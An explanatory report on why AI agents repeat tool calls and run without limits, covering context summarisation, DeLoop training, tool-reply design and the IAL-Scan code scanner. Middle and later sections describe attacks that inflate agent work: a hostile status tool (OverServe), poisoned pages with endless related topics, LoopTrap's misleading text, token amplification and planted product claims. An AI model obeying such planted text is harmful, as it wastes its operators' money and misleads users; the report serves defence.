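A loop becomes harder to leave the longer it lasts. In two looping responses from OpenThinker3-1.5B, the probability of the model's top choice rose towards 1 as the text repeated. In a divisibility problem, the student got stuck listing the same few sums. When its teacher, QwQ-32B, took over in the middle of that list, all five of the teacher's greedy attempts stayed in the loop.

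A very small amount of repetitive training data is enough to produce this effect. In one version of the graph experiment, one in every thousand training examples only went back and forth between the start and the junction. The trained model behaved almost normally at first, but each time it came back to the junction, it became more likely to return to the start, until it was nearly certain to do so. Ordinary training text includes some passages that repeat many times, so large language models could pick up the same tendency.

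Repetition also causes trouble in production software. *Solving LLM Repetition Problem in Production* (Wang, Zou and Min, 2025) describes a system that used greedy decoding to explain the code behind financial transactions. It often repeated a business rule or method name until it reached its output limit, and processing that normally took 28 minutes took 40 to 160. One remedy that worked was to train the model on pairs of answers, one with repetition and one without, so that it learned to favour answers without repetition.

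### From repeated text to repeated tool calls

These experiments concern text that a model writes without interruption. Applying them to tool calls is a reasonable inference, because a model writes a tool call token by token like any other text. After an empty search, the old query is already in the context and easy to repeat, while a better query could take many forms. But the tool's reply also enters the context after every call, and this new text may break a pattern that would otherwise continue.

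Some evidence suggests that randomness can free an agent from a loop. In *Probing an Embodied LLM*, Zenkri and Brock (2026) had GPT-4o solve a simulated puzzle box with interlocking parts. Sometimes the program told the model the opposite of what its move had done. With accurate reports, the model solved the puzzle 23.3% of the time. When 40% of the reports were false, its success rate almost tripled and it repeated sequences of moves less often. The false reports probably caused the drop in repetition, because Zenkri and Brock controlled them, but it is less certain that fewer loops caused the higher success rate.

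In a more direct test, however, two standard remedies for repeated text did not reduce repeated tool calls. *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested them on Qwen3-8B, a small open model. With greedy decoding, the agent repeated at least one call in 57.3% of its tasks. The figure was 63.3% at a temperature of 0.7 and 65.7% with a penalty on tokens the agent had already used. The two higher figures each come from a single pass through 300 tasks, so the increases may be partly due to chance. The agent also solved slightly more tasks with either setting.

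### What happens when the harness summarises the history

*DeLoop* looks for a cause in the agent's history. It counts a step as an exact repeat when the same call gets the same observation, as in step 2 of the bridge example, ignoring differences in spacing and argument order. A run with even one repeat counts as looping and is included in the *loop rate*. Qwen3-8B's looping runs averaged 6.5 repeats.

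Most of the tests use CodeGym, a benchmark that turns coding problems into tasks an agent solves through tool calls. In one task, the agent had to count clusters of online servers on a grid. It searched for an unvisited server three times and got the same location each time, because it hadn't marked that server as visited.

When a run gets long, the harness has to shorten the history. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) explains that agents commonly have the language model write a summary. Most keep the full transcript in storage but give the model only the shortened version from then on. In the *DeLoop* experiments, the harness shortened the history once it passed 4,096 tokens. It kept the instructions, the task and the six latest messages, and the agent's own model summarised everything in between.

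| Model | Loop rate with full history | Loop rate with summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 29.0% | 57.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 33.3% | 42.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 26.0% | 38.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.0% | 43.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 40.8% | 47.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 46.5% | 65.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 33.1% | 61.9% |

Summaries made every model except Llama loop more. The Gemini figures include only tasks long enough for the harness to write a summary. On those tasks, summaries increased looping in Gemini 3.1 Pro by a factor of 1.9. *DeLoop* also gives a larger factor, 2.9, but that compares these long tasks with all tasks.

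The Gemini agents had to summarise after only 1,400 tokens, because their runs were short. Commercial agents can usually wait much longer. In an example from *Context Compaction Theory*, Claude Fable 5 has a history of 800,000 tokens to summarise. The table's loop rates therefore show that summaries can cause repetition, but are a poor guide to how often this happens in everyday use.

Looping runs also fail more often. Across six Qwen3 and Gemini models with summaries, 59.5% of looping runs failed on average, compared with 33.4% of the others. The gap was widest for Gemini 3.1 Pro, with failure rates of 47.6% and 11.7%. Repeated calls may explain only part of the gap. They use up an agent's limited steps, but hard tasks could also cause both the loops and the failures.

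### Removing the record of one call

To test whether missing history causes repeats, Chen and colleagues took 300 points where Qwen3-8B was about to choose its next step after a summary. They made two versions of the context at each point, identical except that one lacked the agent's latest tool call and its result. They had the model choose its next step eight times from each. The model repeated that call in 3.3% of the samples with the record present and 48.8% with it removed.

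This is strong evidence that a missing record can cause a repeat, because nothing else in the context changed. But the test is harsher than ordinary compression, which would have kept the latest call and summarised older ones, so the 48.8% does not estimate how often a summary leads to a repeat.

A second test covered 150 points where the agent had looped. The model chose the repeated call 16.5% of the time with the full history and 53.3% of the time without the record of the earlier call. The record had its strongest effect immediately after the call, when the model repeated it only 4.9% of the time, and the effect weakened as more history built up.

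Mentioning a call in the context reduced repeats only if the context showed that the agent had already made the call. When the context showed only that the agent had proposed the call, the model made it 74% of the time, the same rate as when the context didn't mention it. This may matter for summaries, which can easily fail to distinguish a planned step from a completed one.

Min, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, also report that repeatedly compressing an agent's context leads it to repeat more of its exploration and makes its results vary more from run to run. *Adapting Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents with Counterfactual Continuations* (2026) tested two newer models, GPT-5.6 Luna and MiniMax-M3, in a simulated world of phone apps. Both took more steps when the harness compressed their history, often because they were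 trying to recover lost information. Most compressions did little harm, but a small number caused severe damage.

Repeating a step is sometimes useful. If a summary has dropped a fact that the agent needs, it makes sense to look it up again, even though a log would show the second lookup as an exact repeat.

### Why memory loss is only part of the cause

Qwen3-8B looped in 29.0% of runs even with its full history. When the harness summarised part of the history, 25.2% of runs repeated a call that was still in the context word for word, and another 32.1% repeated only summarised calls. Lost history therefore explains most of the increase, but not the repetition of calls that were still in the context.

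Forgetting does not seem to be the whole problem, because agents still loop often when they have a record of their past actions. Chen and colleagues tested three summaries that included such a record. The agent looped in 52.0% of runs with a trace of every call, 54.0% with a set of warnings about past actions, and 62.7% with a ledger of what it had tried, compared with 57.3% with the ordinary summary. On Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a trace of past actions did worse than any other form of compression they tested.

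This is surprising, because a one-line note about a single call worked almost as well as the original record in another test. A single note may be easier to use than an entry in a long list. Qwen3-8B also wrote its own summaries, and such a small model may have left things out. A stronger model might make better use of a log.

The newest models also repeat steps more often when they lose their full history. *Same Context, Different Agents* (Sourati, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on 1,514 tasks that required evidence from files, databases, documents and the web. In one setup, where a short working memory that the model rewrote after every step replaced the full history, both strong and weak models repeated actions more often.

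GPT-5.5 had the most severe loops. On one set of questions about business data, 42% of its runs reached 100 or more model calls, compared with none when it kept its full history. Each rewrite of the memory is also a model call, but that would only double the roughly seven calls GPT-5.5 normally needed on these questions. In one run, it recorded its answer by the ninth call and then took about 300 more actions to check it.

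In 81% of the repeats by GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4, the model rechecked a value that was still in the working memory. Sourati and colleagues attribute such loops to models that keep checking a result they treat as unreliable, which makes the problem partly a failure to stop. But GPT-5.5's longest loops appeared only when it lost its full history, so losing the details of its earlier checks probably contributed.

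The effect varied widely among the strongest models. On questions from the same set that they got wrong, the working memory added an average of 56 calls for GPT-6 Astra and fewer than nine for Claude Opus 5.5.

A longer history can even encourage repetition. In *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026) examined which parts of the context most influenced each word an agent wrote. Words at the same position in its earlier turns had a disproportionate influence, as if the agent were using those turns as a template. The influence of earlier turns grew as the history got longer. This is the closest evidence linking repeated text to repeated actions, although the study measured attention and task scores and did not count repeated calls.

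Wan and colleagues then tried deleting old turns from the history. Across eight simulated tasks, including mazes and web shopping, Qwen3-8B averaged 54.4 with its full history and 68.9 when the harness cut the history back to the latest turn each time it reached 12 turns. Adding a summary of the deleted turns made no difference, so most of the benefit seems to have come from removing old text. They also tested the method on BrowseComp, the benchmark of hard web searches. The score was 29.3% when the harness periodically cut the history from 12 turns to six, and 25.0% when it always kept only the latest six. Chance could explain part of that gap.

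In CodeGym, by contrast, Qwen3-8B solved 31.7% of tasks with its full history and 25.1% with summaries. Which works better probably depends on the task. An agent that must track which servers it has already marked needs its old steps, while an agent stuck in a bad pattern in a maze may do better without them. A research agent could face either situation, because it needs to know what it has ruled out but can also get stuck on a poor line of search.

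### Training on the step that broke the loop

Because better records did so little, Chen and colleagues changed the model itself. Blocking duplicate calls in the harness had stopped them from running, but the agent kept proposing them just as often. The training method, also called DeLoop, takes its examples from the agent's own runs:

1. The agent works through training tasks, and a program finds every exact repeat.
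2. For each repeat, the program looks for the first later step in the same run that is neither a repeat nor the same call.
3. It pairs the two steps as possible continuations of the history just before the repeat, with the later step as the better one.
4. Training makes the better step more likely relative to the repeat.

In the server example, the repeated search is the worse step and marking the server as visited is the better one. The program needs no correct answers or human labels. It can also use failed runs, which supplied 83% of the 8,000 pairs for Qwen3-8B.

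The training uses *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which minimises

−log σ(β · (Δ<sub>better</sub> − Δ<sub>repeat</sub>))

Each Δ is the change in the log-probability of that step since training began. The function σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant set to 0.05. The loss falls as the better step gains probability relative to the repeat.

The table compares each model before and after training, with summaries in both cases.

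| Model | Loop rate | Tasks solved | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 57.3% → 6.1% | 25.1% → 25.9% | 15.0 → 4.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 42.9% → 12.3% | 45.1% → 52.3% | 15.3 → 8.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 38.5% → 12.9% | 37.7% → 44.8% | 13.5 → 8.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.7% → 2.0% | 17.8% → 19.4% | 17.5 → 5.7 |

Training Qwen3-8B only to imitate the better steps lowered its loop rate to just 37.7%, so contrasting those steps with the repeats matters. Reinforcement learning with a penalty for every repeat lowered the rate to 15.0%. Exact repeats are easier to penalise than searches in general, because a program can identify them without knowing how much searching a question needs. A fixed penalty for every search led to the failures described in the previous section.

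Shorter runs could explain part of the result, since an agent that takes five steps has fewer chances to repeat itself than one that takes 15. Training made the agent finish sooner. At 250 points where the untrained model had looped, the share of next steps that ended the task rose from 3.6% to 24.0%, while the share that matched the recorded better step stayed at about 20%. The model therefore mainly learned to avoid the repeat, often by giving an answer.

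But repeats also became rarer at the same stage of a run. Between the 11th and 15th steps, they fell from 32.8% of steps before training to 7.0% after. The early answers were no less accurate. On the 164 tasks that the trained agent answered within four steps on average, it was right 30.1% of the time, as often as the untrained agent, which took 13 steps.

The training had a small drawback, as it also discouraged some useful repeats. When trying again made sense because the same call had already returned something new, the untrained model made the call 52% of the time and the trained model 36%. This could be a problem for an agent that waits for a slow report or a changing web page.

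### Exact repeats in web research

Chen and colleagues also tested the trained models on web research, using the 830 questions in BrowseComp-Plus. The untrained model made at least one exact repeat on 22.4% of them. Training only on coding tasks reduced this to 6.4%. Adding household tasks in a text-based game and command-line work to the training reduced it to 1.2%, but accuracy stayed the same as before training.

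The training worked less well in ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science experiments. The version with the broader training still looped in 83.5% of runs, down from 96.5%, and the share of tasks it solved fell from 3.5% to 1.5%.

Search agents reword queries much more often than they repeat them exactly. In CodeGym, using summaries instead of the full history raised exact repeats from 6.6% to 24.8% of Qwen3-8B's steps. But near-duplicate calls, which had slightly different arguments or different arguments that returned the same result, fell from 46.7% to 34.3%. With the full history, near-duplicates were also more common in runs that succeeded. Lost history may therefore explain exact repeats much better than reworded queries. However, changing a grid coordinate is not the same as rewording a web search, so this needs testing on search agents.

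## How tool replies keep a search going

An agent decides whether to search again partly based on the last reply it received. Even an agent that remembers every earlier call can have good reason to make another if that reply is inconclusive. The table below gives five such replies from the invented search for the Ostrey Bridge audit.

| What the model reads | Why another call is reasonable | A reply that would settle what to do |
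|---|---|---|
| "No results" | The query may have used the wrong words | "No results. This archive holds every council report from 2015 to 2025, and none mentions the bridge." |
| "Error: request failed" | The fault may be temporary | "Your account can't open this archive. Trying again won't help." |
| "Here are 10 reports" | The audit could be the 11th | "Here are 10 of 12 reports. The other two are on page 2." |
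| "Export in progress" | The export may have finished since | "The export has finished", sent once, when it is true |
| A report on tolls with a list of related topics | One of the topics may lead to the audit | "The related topics come from the site's menu. None of those pages mentions an audit." |

A tool can report only on what it searches. The archive in the first row can rule out the existence of an audit if its collection is complete. A web search engine can't, because the audit may be on a page it never indexed. The search engine can still help by reporting what it searched and whether it ignored any words in the query.

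Even a clear reply doesn't get every agent to abstain. The models in Xie and colleagues' study usually abstained when they found only negative evidence, but Search-R1 almost never did, even when its search tool returned a reason for refusing a query.

Error messages often lead directly to another attempt. In Liu and Zhu's tests, retries after rejected calls made up most of Tongyi DeepResearch's apparent repetition. *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (Felendler, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that write a short program to call several tools at once. If the program fails, the model usually gets the error message word for word, then rewrites and reruns the program until it works or the agent reaches a limit on retries. This works well when the model can correct the mistake, such as a misspelt name, but no revision will help if the account has no permission to read a file.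 A good error message therefore makes clear whether the same request could succeed later, a corrected one could succeed now, or the agent should give up.

A shortened list should include the total number of results, because without it the model can't tell whether to fetch the rest or narrow the query. If the model has 10 results out of 12, it should fetch the other two. It should narrow the query if it has 10 out of 5,000, which is roughly how many the Gemini CLI user's search for "Gmail" found.

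### Moving the wait into the tool

The "in progress" reply is the easiest of the five to fix, because ordinary code can do the waiting. Repeatedly checking whether slow work has finished is called *polling*, and Zuplo found that its AI assistant was using a language model to do it. The assistant edits files in a customer's project, which rebuilds after each edit, and then checks that the build worked. Its tool read the status once and returned "in progress", "success" or "failed". Following its prompt, the model kept calling the tool until the build had succeeded or failed.

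The agent ran a full cycle for each status check, with the whole conversation as input. Caching made the input cheaper, but Zuplo still paid for the output, and the user still had to wait.

Polling can also contribute to the loss of history described in the previous section. The harness kept a file's contents in the assistant's context for only ten steps. Saving a file, waiting for the build, reading the logs and fixing an error could take eight or nine steps, most of them status checks, so the harness was close to removing the contents by the time the model needed them again.

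Zuplo moved the loop into the tool without changing the model. The tool now checks the build every five seconds and replies once it has a final result, or after 90 seconds at the latest. If a build takes a minute, the tool checks it about 12 times, but the model makes only one call. The editing cycle fell to about five steps, so a file now stays in the context for two full cycles.

The tool caps each wait at 90 seconds because it sends nothing while it waits, and many of the servers that relay web traffic close a connection after 100 seconds of silence. If the build is still running after 90 seconds, the tool returns "in progress" as a normal result. The model can then tell the user or call again. Waiting for a build of two and a half minutes takes two calls.

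Zuplo also had to change what the model reads, because a model still instructed to keep calling will poll a tool that has already waited. The developers rewrote the tool's description to explain that the tool waits, and told the model to call again only if the build was still running. They found the old instruction in both the main prompt and a separate set of instructions for one type of project.

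Moving a loop into code doesn't guarantee that it will stop. In Zuplo's first version, a slow status check could keep the tool running past its 90-second deadline, even after the user had pressed stop. The developers fixed this by applying the deadline and the user's stop signal to every status check and pause.

Zuplo's account is good evidence of the cause, because its developers had written the instruction that produced the loop and could see the polling stop when they replaced it. The account is also more reliable than Zuplo's retelling of the $1.6 million weekend, since here the company is describing its own product. Zuplo doesn't report how much money the change saved.

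Buildkite, whose software builds and tests code, has made a similar change. Its new tool waits up to 45 seconds per call. If the build hasn't finished, the reply includes how long it has been running, which helps the model judge whether to keep waiting. The tool also includes an instruction to stop after roughly ten calls in a row, or up to about seven and a half minutes of waiting, and report that the build is still running. The model could ignore that instruction, so it doesn't replace a limit in the harness.

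Waiting inside a tool makes little sense for work that takes hours. Zuplo recommends that the tool return a job number immediately, so the agent can end its turn and start again when a message arrives that the work is done. Expo's *MCP tools for EAS Build and Workflows* shows part of this design in a service for building mobile apps. The tool's reply gives a build number and the status "queued", and the assistant tells the user that it can check later and doesn't have to do anything in the meantime.

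### When the work never finishes

All of these designs rely on the work eventually ending. In *OverServe*, Yu, Mamo and colleagues (2026) show that if the work never ends, an agent can keep checking indefinitely, even if every status report is true. They studied agents in business software, where customers often pay a fixed subscription and the software company pays for each model call. A hostile customer could therefore waste the company's money by making the agent run longer.

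In one attack, a customer adds a status tool to the service and asks the agent to confirm that some background work has finished. For example, the agent might create a chat channel for a team and then check that the staff directory is up to date. The directory may never be up to date if other people keep changing it.

Suppose the directory has received *s*(t) changes by time *t* and has applied *a*(t) of them. The tool reports that the work is complete when

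a(t) = s(t)

If 120 changes have arrived and the directory has applied 100, it is 20 behind. If it applies one change per second and one new change arrives per second, it stays 20 behind forever. The tool could instead remember how many changes had arrived at the first check, and report completion when

a(t) ≥ s(0)

The directory would then reach the target of 120 after 20 seconds, whatever arrived later. That is usually all the user needs to know.

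Yu and colleagues tested both rules on Qwen3.8-27B, an open model from 2026, with a limit of 40 model turns. The table shows the median number of calls.

| Background work | All tool calls | Status checks |
|---|---|---|
| Already finished | 5 | 1 |
| Ten more changes, then none | 37 | 33 |
| Changes continue throughout | 40 (limit) | 36 |
| Changes continue, but the target stays fixed | 22 | 18 |

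The fixed target let the agent finish normally, but the agent still made 18 status checks. A tool that waited before replying, like Zuplo's, would probably have prevented most of those checks too, though the researchers didn't test one. When changes stopped after 45 seconds, the agent still used all its turns because the directory didn't finish processing the backlog in time.

The loop depended on the prompt as well as the tool. With the original request, the agent made four calls and never used the available status tool. The loop appeared only when the request made the agent's stopping point depend on a status that other people kept changing. Developers can create the same situation by accident, for example by asking an agent to wait until a busy queue is empty.

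Raising the limit led to longer loops. On one task with a limit of 200, Qwen3.8-27B went from five calls to 200, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 went from five to 26 and then stopped by itself. But in a simulated world of apps, Claude Sonnet 5's median number of requests rose from 29 to about 2,700. The agents still completed their original tasks, so a company that monitored only success rates would have missed the waste. These figures show what is possible rather than typical, because the researchers selected tasks and tool-prompt combinations that produced large increases.

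### Pages written to keep an agent searching

An attacker who can edit pages the agent reads doesn't need to supply a tool. OpenAI's advice to companies that use agents is to treat the context as untrusted, because retrieved content and tool responses can influence an agent. A research agent is especially vulnerable to pages that suggest further topics, because its job includes following promising leads. If every page suggests five topics and the agent follows them all, the first page leads to five calls, and those lead to 25 more.

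Forcepoint's simulation, published in September 2026, used a source of this kind. According to SC Media, an attacker had poisoned the source so that each lookup returned an inflated number of related topics. A research agent with no limit on its tool calls or on how far it followed the topics made 500 calls, at a simulated cost of $10. A second agent had both limits and a circuit breaker that stops a run when it detects too much fan-out. It made one call, at a cost of $0.02.

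Forcepoint capped the demonstration at 500 calls, so that number is little evidence of how long a real loop would last. The $10 total also depends on the price Forcepoint chose, $0.02 per call. Forcepoint simulated the lookup without a live website and knew of no real case of this attack. An agent that stops after one call has probably done little research, so the demonstration shows that limits can contain the attack, but not that an agent under these particular limits would still be useful.

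Jyotika Singh, the Forcepoint researcher behind the simulation, gives a more realistic example, in which a research agent finds a blog post with a long list of fake related articles and spends an hour following them. TechRadar's *Cloud and AI bills looking a bit high?* reports Forcepoint's point that costs can also get out of control without an attacker, through a badly configured automation or a very long session.

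Getting a poisoned page in front of an agent seems feasible. Hal Triedman and two colleagues found, according to Indicator, that research agents often rely on a handful of Reddit and Wikipedia pages for an entire topic. Adding as few as 13 words to one of those pages made agents recommend products that don't exist. The researchers were trying to change the agents' answers, so their work doesn't show that a similar edit would make agents search longer.

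Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *LoopTrap*, measured that effect directly. They gave eight models 60 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require several steps and tools, and placed misleading text in the material the agents read. The text came in ten types, all meant to make an agent treat its task as unfinished. On average, the agents took 2.33 times as many steps as they did without the text. When another program adapted the text to each model and task, the average rose to 3.57 times, with a maximum of 25.

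The models differed widely. With the fixed text, GPT-4o-mini took 3.5 times as many steps and GLM-5 took 1.31 times as many. Some types of text made Kimi-K2-Thinking finish slightly sooner.

Tasks with a checkable answer tended to resist the attack better. One type of text multiplied the number of steps by 3.58 on technology questions but by only 1.68 on mathematics. This fits the difficulty with ordinary replies, since an agent that can check its own answer depends less on outside signals that it has finished. The pattern isn't consistent, however. Xu and colleagues class scientific research as a vulnerable open-ended task, but a different type of text multiplied the steps by only 1.68 on science questions and by 3.71 on history questions.

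The study also used simulated tools, whose replies were generated by a program. This kept broken websites from affecting the step counts, but the study doesn't show how often an agent would meet such text on the real web. Most of the models date from 2024 or 2025, but newer models are still vulnerable. When Yu and colleagues tried the LoopTrap attack on two tasks with a limit of 40 turns, Claude Sonnet 5 made 2.5 to 4 times as many calls as usual, and Qwen3.8-27B made 2 to 10 times as many.

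Counting steps can understate the cost, because an attacker can also make each step longer. Promptfoo's *Stealthy Tool Chain Amplification* summarises an attack in which a malicious tool server made agents write more than 60,000 tokens for a single query, multiplying the cost by up to 658.

### Unbounded consumption in security rankings

Security organisations now recognise provoked loops as a type of attack. MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems has an entry called *Agentic Resource Consumption*, which includes excessive query fan-out. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) lists 38 threats to agents that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect models to tools. One group includes trapping an agent in a loop that consumes resources, and the recommended defences are monitoring and quotas.

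The best-known ranking comes from OWASP (2026), which publishes lists of software security risks. Its August 2026 list for applications built on language models moved *unbounded consumption*, the category for applications that don't properly control their resource use, from tenth place to sixth. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) says the new edition gives more weight to cost asymmetry, meaning an attacker can trigger very expensive work at almost no cost. Reasoning models and agents with many tools increase the possible damage from a single request.

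A higher rank doesn't necessarily mean that such attacks have become more common, because three quarters of each ranking came from a vote by practitioners and only a quarter from data on 7,714 recorded incidents. Prompt injection, in which hostile text gives a model new instructions, ranked first but would have dropped out of the top ten on the incident data alone. OWASP's category is also much broader than runaway querying. It includes attackers who use stolen credentials to run up a bill and those who send huge numbers of queries to copy a model.

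## Agent programs that run without a limit

Training, lost history and tool replies all affect whether a model asks for another tool call. The harness decides whether to run that call, and some harnesses have no rule that would ever make them refuse. In July 2026, researchers named this fault the *infinite agentic loop* and built IAL-Scan, a program that looks for it in the source code of agents. By their definition, code has the fault when three things are true:

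- A path through the program leads back to a model call, a tool call or another agent.
- Whether the program takes that path again depends on the model's output, a tool's result or an error.
- No effective *bound* covers the path. A bound is a limit on steps, calls, time or money that the harness enforces whatever the model outputs.

"Infinite" is a loose word here, because a full context or an empty account will usually end such a run eventually.

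### A web search with an exit but no bound

One of the researchers' examples comes from dataelement's *BISHENG*, an open platform for building business applications with language models. Part of its code connects the platform to models from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. When one of those models searches the web, the code does the following:

1. It sends the messages so far to the model.
2. It reads a label on the reply that gives the reason the model stopped writing. The label "tool_calls" means that the model wants to use a tool, and "stop" means that it has finished its answer.
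3. If the model wants to search, the code adds the request to the messages.
4. It goes back to step 1 for as long as the label is "tool_calls".

This loop ends only if the model produces a reply labelled "stop". A developer could limit it by changing step 4 so that the code goes back only if the model requests a tool and the code has made fewer than ten model calls. The model can't affect the second condition, because the program counts the calls.

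In September 2026, Moonshot's own sample code for Kimi, its family of models, had the same loop condition and no count. A developer might not notice the missing count. According to the documentation, the model normally gives its finished answer once it has the search results, so a quick test would probably end after two model calls. But Moonshot's guide to tool calls says the code needs a loop because Kimi typically makes more than one call when it searches online. By November, Moonshot had rewritten Kimi's *Use Web Search* page around separate search services and removed the loop, but this didn't change programs that developers had already based on the old sample.

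The sample's only real limit is the size of the context. In Moonshot's demonstration, one search added 13,046 tokens, and the Kimi K3 model can read a million. If every search added that many, the context would be full after about 76 searches and the next request would fail. Moonshot recommends K3 for web search because its large context makes this error less likely. That is sensible for ordinary use, but a larger context also lets a stuck agent search for longer.

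### Retrying until the output is readable

Other loops start from an error. LiteRAG, an open-source project, has a planner that asks a language model for a plan and then tries to parse it, or convert it into a form the program can use. If parsing fails, the planner discards the error and asks again. It also asks again if it rejects a parsed plan. It has no cap on retries, time or tokens.

If the prompt stays the same and the program uses greedy decoding, the model will tend to write the same unreadable plan each time. The developer presumably expected bad plans to be occasional and a second attempt to fix them, which is reasonable when the model's output is partly random.

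IAL-Scan found a similar loop in the code for NVIDIA's *AI Virtual Assistant for Customer Service*, a template that companies can adapt. If the model returns an empty reply, the assistant adds the message "Respond with a real output" and calls the model again. These calls run in a `while True` loop that ends only when the model returns text or a tool call. Each empty reply also makes the context a little longer.

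LangChain's *Build a Customer Support Bot*, an official tutorial for the LangGraph toolkit, contains the same loop with an identically worded message, so NVIDIA's developers probably took it from there. Sample code leaves out safeguards to stay short, and NVIDIA seems to have published the short version as part of a product.

LangGraph caps the number of steps in a workflow, which ended the loop of near-identical database queries described earlier. The cap wouldn't help here because this loop repeats within a single step.

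### What a bound guarantees

With a bound, it is possible to prove that a loop ends without knowing anything about the model. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Bounded Loops*, give the argument for a loop that may make at most *m* attempts. A counter *k* starts at 0 and increases by 1 on every pass, and the loop continues only while

k < m

The loop never lowers *k*, so *k* reaches *m* after at most *m* passes and the loop ends. The proof doesn't depend on the model's output. *λ<sub>A</sub>* (Liu, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof of the same result for agents that alternate reasoning with tool calls. An agent with a limit of *n* steps ends within *n* steps, even if the model never chooses to finish.

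Both proofs assume that each call ends. A counter can't help if a tool call hangs forever, because the program never reaches the next count. Zuplo's build tool had a milder form of this problem when one slow status check kept it running past its deadline. A step limit therefore also needs a time limit that can interrupt a call already under way.

An agent can also have a step limit but no way to stop before reaching it. In the agents that Liu studied, the model ends a run by calling a tool named "terminate". If a developer leaves that tool out, an agent with a limit of 20 steps will use all 20 on every request, even easy ones, though the limit caps the waste.

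A sound design lets agents declare when they are finished and also sets a fixed limit. Bhardwaj and colleagues describe a harness that DeepSeek released in August 2026, which gives the same goal to one fresh agent after another. The agents declare when the goal is complete, and the harness doesn't check whether they are right. It also caps the number of rounds, so the run ends even if no agent declares the goal complete.

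### A limit on the wrong loop

A limit applies only to the loop it is set on. Suppose the agent looking for the Ostrey Bridge audit can make ten searches, and a second agent checks its report. If the report doesn't include the audit, the checker restarts the search agent with ten new searches. The audit doesn't exist, so the checker never approves a report. After 50 rejections, the system has run 500 searches, although the search agent has always stayed within its limit.

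The inner loop of searching has a limit here, but the outer loop of checking and restarting has none. Anthropic's server-side search can also run without a limit, because the developer's program can resume the model every time the server pauses it.

It may seem enough to limit how often each agent can restart another. Bhardwaj and colleagues show why this can fail. A restarted agent needs a fresh allowance, or it could do nothing. If the restart also resets its count of repairs, two agents can restart each other forever, and neither counter ever runs out. Their solution is one limit for the whole run that no restart can reset. If the run allows *R* rounds of repair, and agent *i* can make m<sub>i</sub> attempts per round, then

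total attempts ≤ (R + 1) × Σ m<sub>i</sub>

With limits of ten and five attempts and three rounds of repair, the total can't exceed 4 × 15 = 60 attempts, compared with 15 without repairs. A developer can work this out before starting the run.

The count also has to survive a crash. If the program keeps it only in memory, a restart resets it to zero. Bhardwaj and colleagues' engine instead reads the number of rounds from a permanent log. When they removed this safeguard to see whether their tests would detect the change, the test ran without ending instead of reporting a failure.

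Their own work also contained six declared limits that nothing enforced. A line such as "maximum attempts: 10" in a settings file is therefore only weak evidence that a loop is bounded. The program also has to read the number and act on it.

*Don't Regenerate, Debug* (2026) describes a working agent that repairs faulty code for AI chips and has limits at several levels. It can take up to 240 turns in one session and 600 on one task across all attempts, so starting new sessions doesn't give it unlimited turns. It also has a time limit and a maximum of five repair rounds. The researchers kept these limits even in experiments that removed other parts of the system, because the loop would not end without the limits.

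### How IAL-Scan searches for missing bounds

No program can determine, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. This is the *halting problem*, a classic result in computer science, and tools that check for endless loops therefore have to approximate, as *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (2026) explains. IAL-Scan asks a narrower question. It doesn't predict whether an agent will stop, only whether the code contains a bound that would force it to. It works in five stages:

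1. **Extract the parts.** The program reads the source code without running it, and lists the loops, model calls, tool calls, exits, limits and places where the message history grows.
2. **Join them in a graph.** Each part that matters to a loop becomes a point, and a line connects two points when one can lead to the other. In the BISHENG example, the loop leads to the model call and the growing list of messages, and a further line leads back to the start.
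3. **Find the cycles.** The program looks for groups of points where it is possible to leave any point and get back to it. It ignores exits and limits at this stage.
4. **Check the bounds.** For each cycle that can repeat costly work, it checks whether a limit applies to that cycle. A limit on an inner loop doesn't count for an outer one, and an exit that depends on the model doesn't count at all. The program also drops harmless cycles, such as code that reads a long list page by page.
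5. **Filter the doubtful cases.** A language model, GPT-5.5, reads the relevant code and can suggest dropping a case, for example because the loop is only part of a test. It can't add new ones.

The first two stages are harder than they sound because many agents contain no visible loop. In LangGraph, a developer defines the workflow as connections between steps, and a loop forms when one connection leads back to an earlier step. In AutoGen, another toolkit, several agents take turns in a group chat, and the toolkit's own code runs the loop. IAL-Scan therefore needs information about how each toolkit works, and it covers eight of them. When its developers removed this information, IAL-Scan raised 276 alerts instead of 74 but found fewer of the real faults.

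### 68 loops in 47 projects

The researchers ran IAL-Scan on 6,549 public agent projects written in Python, about 33 million lines of code. The first four stages left 340 possible faults in 264 projects, and GPT-5.5 reduced these to 74. Two researchers then inspected each case independently and confirmed 68, in 47 projects.

| What repeats without a bound | Loops | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Retries after an error or a rejected output | 17 | 25.0% |
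| Tool calls, for as long as the model requests them | 16 | 23.5% |
| Conversation between agents | 14 | 20.6% |
| A workflow that leads back to an earlier step | 9 | 13.2% |
| Messages that start the agent again | 7 | 10.3% |
| Agents that restart, delegate to or evaluate others | 5 | 7.4% |

The third row lists the kind of fault described in the $47,000 story. The story is unverified, but code that would permit such a loop exists.

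Of the tool's 74 reports, 68 were confirmed, which gives it a *precision* (the share of its reports that are correct) of 91.9%. In the six mistaken reports, the loop had a limit that was hard to find in the code, such as a toolkit's default maximum of three rounds.

Precision doesn't measure how many loops IAL-Scan missed. To look for missed loops, the researchers searched the same code with two simpler methods, OpenAI's Codex and a method that sent files to GPT-5.5 one at a time. These found seven real faults that IAL-Scan had not reported, which means IAL-Scan found 68 of the 75 known faults, or at most 91% of all faults. The true share is probably lower, because the comparison covered only the 264 projects where IAL-Scan had already found something suspicious, and nobody checked the other 6,285 for missed loops.

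The results also vary from run to run because the last stage relies on a language model. When the researchers repeated the analysis twice, IAL-Scan found 64 and then 60 of the same 68 faults.

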